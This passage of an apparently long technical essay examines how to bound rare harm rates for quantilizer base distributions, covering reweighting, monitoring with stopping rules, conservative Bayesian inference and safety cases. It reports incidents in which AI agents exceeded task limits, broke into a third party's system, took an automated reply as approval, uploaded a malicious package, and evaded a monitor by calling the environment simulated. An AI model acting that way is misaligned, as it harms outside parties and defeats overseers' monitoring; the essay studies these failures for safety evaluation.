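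| AISI, September, simulated | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 17% to 44% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 1% to 17% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 to 7% |

The Clopper–Pearson intervals assume 150 runs per model for Anthropic's test. For AISI's September test, they assume 48, the smallest number of runs that gives both 29.2% and 6.3%.

All of them also assume that the runs were independent, but in July some agents used what others had left behind. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI counted came from a single sustained effort by one agent. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than the table shows, even for a repeat of the same exercise.

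The intervals are of little use for any other setting. AISI says that it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts, and Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against reading 10 in 122 as a failure rate for commercial products. Anthropic doesn't know how often the conditions in its simulation, such as an impossible task or unclear permission, arise in real use. Instructions also change the rate, but after AISI rewrote them to say that only listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated outside target.

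The estimated rate of dangerous actions can depend heavily on which contexts are searched. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security exercises in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents made up of six runs, or about 4 runs in 100,000 (interval 2 to 9). It later found a fourth incident, of one run, among transcripts that the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1.5 in 100 million (interval 0.6 to 3).

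The second rate is about 3,000 times lower than the first, although the incidents are almost the same. It is close to the one in 100 million that a quantilizer might need, but it would be a poor reason to approve a base. A base that does harm 21% of the time in one kind of context, as Mythos 5 did in July, has an average rate below one in 100 million only if that context comes up less than about once in 20 million decisions.

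TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, but estimating a rate would also require the number of runs and the conditions of each. On 16 October, three US agencies published voluntary guidance that defines "control incidents" as significant actions by highly capable agents that exceed the limits of their task or of human oversight without anyone directing them to. This may lead to better records, since shared definitions would make counts comparable, but evaluators would still have to report the runs without incidents.

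### Reweighting the test

If only the mix of contexts has changed, an evaluator can correct the old results without repeating the test. Let d be the distribution of contexts in the test and d′ the new distribution. Each harmful action found in context x counts as d′(x)/d(x) instead of 1, and the estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of draws. This is importance sampling with d as the proposal.

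The correction weakens the bound from a clean test. Suppose 10,000 draws produced no failures, but only 100 of them came from chaotic mornings, which will make up 20% of real use. Those 100 draws each get a weight of 20, so the upper bound on the harm rate rises from 0.03% to about 0.6%. The 100 draws alone bound the harm rate on chaotic mornings at about 3%, and multiplying that by the mornings' 20% share of real use gives the same figure.

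Evaluators rarely know d(x) and d′(x), but they can estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell test contexts from logged real ones. With equal numbers of both, the classifier's odds that a context is real estimate the weight. If the classifier separates the two groups perfectly, they don't overlap and no reweighting is possible. Separation also suggests that the base can tell tests from real use, since a capable model can probably notice any difference that a simple classifier can.

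Reweighting can't correct the results if the harm done by an action has changed, or if the base behaved differently because it recognized the test.

### Refusing unfamiliar contexts

An agent could also stop, or ask a person, whenever a context looks unlike anything in the test. In the earlier example, new contexts are 1% of the total and have a harm rate of one in 1,000. A detector that catches 90% of them leaves one in 1,000 decisions in undetected new contexts and cuts the average harm rate to about one in a million, which is still 100 times the validated rate. To limit the harm from new contexts to one in 100 million decisions, the detector would have to miss at most one in 1,000 new contexts.

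A detector meant to flag unfamiliar contexts will probably also flag many familiar ones. Evaluators can easily measure these false alarms, but to measure how often it misses unfamiliar contexts, they need examples that nobody anticipated. They can hold back some known kinds of context and check whether the detector flags them, but this only tests it on shifts similar to the ones they thought of.

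Refusal has to be possible and safe. In the fourth Claude incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort, but a misconfiguration blocked the command. The model tried to give up seven more times, then broke into a third party's system. Asking for permission can also fail. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra often asked before attacking and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. For a trading agent, doing nothing can lose money if the firm holds a large position in a falling market.

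Some shifts don't produce unfamiliar contexts. For example, the morning after the exchanges link their systems looks like any other, so an agent that refuses to act only in unfamiliar contexts will make the price-gap trade as usual.

### Testing against the worst mix

A designer who can't predict the new mix of contexts can consider the worst case. If no context can become more than w times as frequent, the worst mix puts all its weight on the most harmful 1/w of the tested contexts. Finding these contexts uses the same calculation as a quantilizer with q = 1/w, with harm in place of proxy utility.

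Two bases with the same average harm rate can be affected very differently by a change in the mix of situations. Suppose a test covers 1,000 equally common kinds of morning and the average harm rate is one in 100 million. If every kind has that rate, changing the mix leaves the average the same. If ten kinds have a rate of one in a million and the rest are harmless, then w = 50 raises the average to one in 2 million, and w = 100 or more raises it to one in a million.

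Telling these bases apart requires a harm rate for each kind of morning. With plain sampling, bounding each rate at one in a million takes 3 million draws with no harmful action per kind of morning, or 3 billion in total. That is ten times as many as it takes to bound the average rate at one in 100 million. Importance sampling might greatly reduce the number of draws needed for known types of harm.

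This test covers only mixtures of contexts that somebody thought to include. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the worst prompt have a similar limit. After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic expanded its standard tests to include exercises with no permitted solution. AISI considers past incidents a valuable source of tests, but says that how to find failures no earlier model has shown is "an urgent and open technical question".

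### Monitoring with a stopping rule

Designers can also keep testing after release and stop the agent if harm becomes too common. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for putting more emphasis on this approach. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before wider internal use, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, under monitoring.

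Monitoring can detect a large shift much faster than it can confirm a tiny harm rate. At 1,000 decisions a day, three days without harm lower the zero-failure upper bound on the harm rate to one in 1,000, but lowering it to one in a million takes about eight years without harm.

Evaluators who check the results every day need a rule that allows for repeated looks. One such rule compares the tolerated rate, here one in a million, with the shifted rate that the designer fears, here one in 1,000:

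1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each harmless decision, multiply the score by 0.999, which is roughly how much less likely that result is at the higher rate.
3. After each harmful decision, multiply it by 1,000.
4. Stop the agent if the score reaches 20.

If the true rate is no higher than the tolerated one, then by Ville's inequality the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the agent runs and however often anyone checks the score. If the rate has shifted to 1 in 1,000 from the start, there is a 98% chance of a harmful action in the first 3,900 decisions, and a single harmful action that early is enough to stop the agent.

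The rule reacts slowly if the world changes later. After 30 harmless days, the score is so low that it would typically take about six harmful actions to reach 20. The standard fix, called CUSUM, resets the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so the first harmful action always stops the agent. This gives up the 1-in-20 guarantee, because even when the rate of harmful actions is within the tolerance, one will eventually occur and stop the agent, about once in three years at 1,000 decisions a day.

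Any such rule allows at least one harmful action before it stops the agent, so it limits repeated harm but can't prevent a single catastrophe. If the judge catches a share s of harmful actions, an average of 1/s of them happen, including the one that stops the agent. That share can be low even when the harm is serious. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the transcript in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning had described the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

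Slow detection adds to the damage. AISI's agents began their unsanctioned actions on 25 July, but the alert didn't come until 28 July. The team then contained the incident within an hour. Anthropic found its fourth incident in August, seven months after it happened.

The simplest quantilizer acts on only one of its draws in each context, so a judge can examine the rest, which come from real contexts, and catch some harm earlier. In the running example, the agent meets about ten new contexts a day and makes 100 draws in each, and about one of those 1,000 draws is harmful. If harmful draws don't always score highest, the judge will often see one before the agent carries one out. At a minute per draw, reading all 100,000 of a day's draws would take more than 200 people, while reading the 1,000 from unfamiliar contexts would take two. Reading only those 1,000 again depends on recognizing which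 contexts are unfamiliar, and the judge has to recognize harm in situations that the designers didn't foresee.

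## Choosing the quantile from an uncertain estimate

Monitoring can stop an agent after it has done harm, but the designers must choose a quantile before it acts at all. Suppose the evidence supports an upper bound B on the base's expected cost, and the designers will tolerate an expected cost of at most K per decision. The guarantee limits the quantilizer's expected cost to B/q, so the smallest safe quantile is

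q = B/K.

When harm is binary, B is a bound on the base harm rate and K is the tolerated chance of harm per decision.

| Upper bound on the base harm rate | Smallest q, tolerating 10⁻³ | Smallest q, tolerating 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | none (the rule gives 10) |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00001 | 0.001 |

The top right cell has no solution, because even an agent that imitates the base might do harm ten times as often as the designers tolerate. The base's true probability of harm may be below the upper bound, but the evidence doesn't show this, so the designers need a tighter bound, a better base or a higher tolerance.

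The ceiling on the quantilizer's harm rate scales with any error in B, so if the base distribution's true harm rate is 30 times B, the ceiling is 30 times the tolerance.

A safety margin can give up fairly little of the gain in average score. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 0.1% of actions average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean and the top 1% average 2.67. Raising q from 0.001 to 0.01 gives up about a fifth of the gain for a tenfold margin, and a hundredfold margin gives up about half. These losses are larger when scores have a long tail, since more of the gain then comes from the very best actions.

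### Combining the evidence

A clean test of n draws gives a zero-failure bound of 3/n. The designers then divide by s, the share of harms the judge catches, and multiply by w, the largest factor by which any context becomes more common in use:

B = 3w/(sn).

With 300 million clean draws, the bound starts at 10⁻⁸. If the judge catches half of the harms, the bound rises to 2 × 10⁻⁸, and w = 50 raises it to 10⁻⁶. The smallest safe q is then 100 times as large as it first appeared. Here s must be the catch rate for the kind of harm the judge catches least often, for the same reason as in the example of blunders and manipulation.

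If the designers are 95% confident in each of these three numbers, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%. To be 95% confident in all three together, they need 98.3% confidence in each, which raises the 3 in the formula to 4.1.

Evaluators who have used several methods should add the results for different kinds of harm. Suppose importance sampling estimates the probability of the known kinds at 2 in a billion, and 10 million plain draws contain no harm of any other kind. The plain draws bound the probability of the unknown kinds at 3 in 10 million, which is about 150 times the estimate for the known ones, so a more precise estimate of the known harms would hardly change q.

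If two methods each give a 95% upper bound on the same harm, using whichever is lower can raise the chance of error from 5% to 10%. Red-teaming gives only a lower bound, but that can reveal a mistake. If a search finds harmful replies with a total probability of one in a million, and sampling has put the rate for the same prompt below one in 100 million, the judge or the sampling has almost certainly failed.

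### The chance that the argument is wrong

All of these corrections assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability applies only on that condition. Let X be the harmful event and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A).

They imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in that case, the overall probability is just over one in a million.

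Suppose tests of a base distribution support a 10⁻⁸ probability that a draw is harmful, but there is a 1% chance that the judge or the sampling model is mistaken.

| Harm rate if the argument is wrong | Overall harm rate | Smallest q, tolerating 10⁻³ | Smallest q, tolerating 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1 in a million | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00002 | 0.002 |

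In the first two rows, the claimed 10⁻⁸ contributes at most 1% of the total, so the overall rate would be almost the same if the tests had shown that harm was impossible.

A 1% chance of error isn't high by the standards of published science. Ord and colleagues cite a model-based estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or transcription.

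To estimate the chance of error, they divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and multiply the probabilities that each is adequate. For a base distribution, the theory includes the assumption that hidden costs are never negative. The model covers the judge, the contexts and the independence of the draws, and the calculations include the code that computes the weights. If the theory and the calculations are each 99.9% likely to be right and the model 99%, the chance of an error somewhere is about 1.2%.

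Ord and colleagues note that a flawed argument can overstate a risk as well as understate it, but when the claimed probability is tiny, almost any other value is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this point to a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake in such an estimate is vastly larger than the estimate itself.

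A second, independent argument reduces the doubt. The evaluator might ask people who had no part in designing the judge to read 10,000 draws. If they find no harm, the harm rate is at most about 3 in 10,000, even if the judge is useless. Taking that limit at face value, the overall rate is about 0.01 × 0.0003, or 3 in a million, so the smallest safe q is 0.003 for a tolerance of 10⁻³ and 0.3 for a tolerance of 10⁻⁵. However, the second test adds little if the people and the judge would both miss the same manipulation, or if the base recognizes both tests.

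### Conservative Bayesian inference

In the early 1990s, the builders of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor had to show that its protection software would fail at most once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Experts disagreed about whether the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup, and the regulators accepted that figure. At one stage, the reasoning seemed to be that anyone fairly confident of one in 10,000 could safely treat one in 1,000 as the true rate.

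Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, asked when such reasoning is valid. Suppose an expert believes with probability 1 − x that the failure rate is at most y, and can say nothing more. The worst beliefs consistent with that statement put 1 − x exactly at y and x on certain failure. The expert's probability of failure on the next occasion is then at most

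x + y − xy.

To claim a bound of one in 1,000 this way, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident in a bound of one in 10,000. The doubt x usually matters far more than the bound y.

Dividing this whole figure by q is too pessimistic for a quantilizer, because the harm rate after selection can't exceed 100%. The worst case is x + (1 − x)y/q. If x is 0.01%, y is 10⁻⁸ and the tolerance is 10⁻³, the designers can use a q as small as about 0.000011, whereas the simple division would require about 0.1. But if x is larger than the tolerance, these beliefs alone don't guarantee that any q meets it.

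Clean tests help a great deal, because a base that always did harm would fail the first one. Zhao and colleagues later used the same method to calculate how confident an assessor can be in a bound, but Bishop and colleagues calculate the probability that the next test fails. An expert who is 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.0005 can claim only that this probability is at most 0.0105 before any tests. The bound drops to 0.000573 after 50 clean tests and 0.000504 after 1,000, but it never falls below 0.0005, no matter how many tests are clean.

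Suppose a designer is 99% confident that a base's harm rate is at most 10⁻⁸ and then sees 10,000 clean draws. The worst case puts the remaining 1% on a harm rate of about one in 10,000, which would still pass this test 37% of the time. That 1% therefore adds about 0.01 × 0.37 × 0.0001, or 3.7 in 10 million, to the expected harm rate, for a total of 3.8 in 10 million. The smallest safe q is about 0.0004 for a tolerance of 10⁻³ and 0.04 for 10⁻⁵. Under the zero-failure bound from the same draws, the smallest allowed q would be 0.3 for the first tolerance, and no q would be allowed for the second.

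The worst-case beliefs depend on the measure being calculated, and Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing the worst case for one measure to calculate another gives results that are too optimistic. If the designer in the example asks about the next million draws, the worst case puts the doubt on a rate of about 5 in a million. A distribution with that rate would almost certainly pass the test and then almost certainly produce a harmful draw. The doubt therefore contributes nearly 1% to the probability of at least one harmful draw, whereas reusing the earlier worst case would give 0.37%. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, works out the correct worst case for the probability that software will run without failure in future.

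The method also assumes that the judge makes no errors and that the tests represent real use. More clean draws reduce uncertainty about the harm rate, but not about the judge's accuracy.

### What a safety case for a base would state

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) stresses that engineers maintain it from the start of development until they retire the system. A safety case for the trading firm's base distribution might contain the following, though the figures are invented.

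| Part | What the firm would write |
|---|---|
| Definition of harm | Any trade that manipulates a market or costs outsiders more than $1 million |
| Contexts | Market mornings from ten years of the firm's logs, shares only |
| Judge | A model that caught at least half of the planted harms of every kind, with people reviewing its flags |
| Estimator | 410 million independent draws from the finished base, none harmful |
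| Shift assumption | No kind of morning becomes more than 50 times as common, and the base doesn't behave differently under test |
| Bound | A base harm rate of at most one in a million in use |
| Quantile | q = 0.1, for a tolerated risk of one in 100,000 per decision |
| Conditions for withdrawal | A confirmed harm, a change to the base, prompt or judge, a new market, or a kind of morning that exceeds the limit of 50 |

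The firm would also have to state how likely the argument is to be wrong and what base harm rate it expects in that case. At q = 0.1 the bound uses the whole tolerance, leaving no room for the argument to be wrong. If the firm raises q to 0.2 and accepts a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, it must also show that the base harm rate would be at most about one in 10,000 if it were.

The arithmetic supports withdrawing the case after a single harm. If 75 million clean draws had given the designer 95% confidence in a rate of at most 10⁻⁸, one harmful draw would reduce that confidence to at most about 16%, because such a draw is 100 times as likely at 10⁻⁸ as at the 10⁻¹⁰ the designer had expected. In the self-driving example, Zhao and colleagues find that after one death the worst-case method needs 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, while an assessor who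 began by treating all rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion.

### How developers' safety cases treat rare events

Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to adopt safety cases, but their published criteria are mostly qualitative. Anthropic's policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), calls for an "affirmative case" that the company has reduced the risks from misaligned models "to acceptable levels". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another developer that sets its thresholds by whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a described threat scenario. The scenario has to be plausible, but the test doesn't require an estimate of how often it would happen.

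OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says the unpredictable complexity of each new generation of models makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines ask developers to track whether models recognize when they are being tested and to set thresholds that block further training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several layers of protection and a safety review before each new stage, in which the company judges whether the combined protections are sufficient.

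Layers of protection are a reasonable response to failures that nobody can count, and the Sizewell engineers also relied on a second system. But setting a quantilizer's q requires a numerical estimate, because q is calculated by dividing one probability by another.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish a probability stated in a claim, such as a limit on the chance of a given loss, from confidence that the claim is true. A safety case for a base distribution needs both. For a seven-part fragment of a case arguing that a model cannot help with cyberattacks, they calculate that 95% confidence overall requires 99.3% confidence in each part. They doubt that developers could easily reach this, and they leave open whether any practical method can provide the confidence needed for catastrophic harms. The calculation assumes that the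 parts are independent and that all must hold, so separate arguments for the same claim might give more confidence.

### Does a usable quantile survive?

The designer with 99% prior confidence and 10,000 clean draws could use a q of 0.04 at a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, which is still fairly strong selection. Even a rough bound may improve the choice of q. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses catastrophic risk from AI, argues that risk managers must often use imprecise, disputed probabilities from expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. A designer who distrusts the bound can raise q, often without losing much of the benefit.

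The weakness of this reply is that the 0.04 depends on 99% confidence that did not come from the 10,000 draws. Plain sampling also cannot show what the harm rate would be if the judge missed harmful actions or the contexts were wrong. On this view, the designers must trust the base distribution for some other reason, and testing mainly checks that trust.

Bishop and colleagues describe one such reason. An expert may believe that a very simple, formally checked system has some chance of having no faults. They think experts would find this easier to defend than a claim that a complex system fails extremely rarely. In their example, the expert is 90% confident that the system has no faults and 99% confident that its failure rate is at most 0.0005. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the worst-case failure probability is 0.000032, compared with 0.000504 without the 90% confidence in no faults.

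We can't justify expecting little harm where the judge fails if the base is a language model that gives some probability to every text, but we might if the base is a restricted set of actions. For example, if a trading firm's order system rejects any trade large enough to move the market, and engineers can verify that system, the firm has a reason to expect few crashes even where its judge fails. Much of the safety would then come from the restriction, which would protect only against harms that depend on the size of a trade. The long record of what people do gives a different reason to trust a human base, but that reason applies only partly to a model trained to imitate people.

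These other reasons matter more when the tolerance is lower. With a 1% chance of error and a second, independent test of 10,000 draws, the measurements supported a q of 0.003 at a tolerance of 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵, they supported a q of 0.3, and the top 30% of actions average only about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean if scores follow a bell curve. At 10⁻⁶, the rule gives a q of 3, but q can't exceed 1, which is imitation. The designers therefore couldn't justify even imitation without independent grounds for expecting the base to be safe when their tests are wrong.
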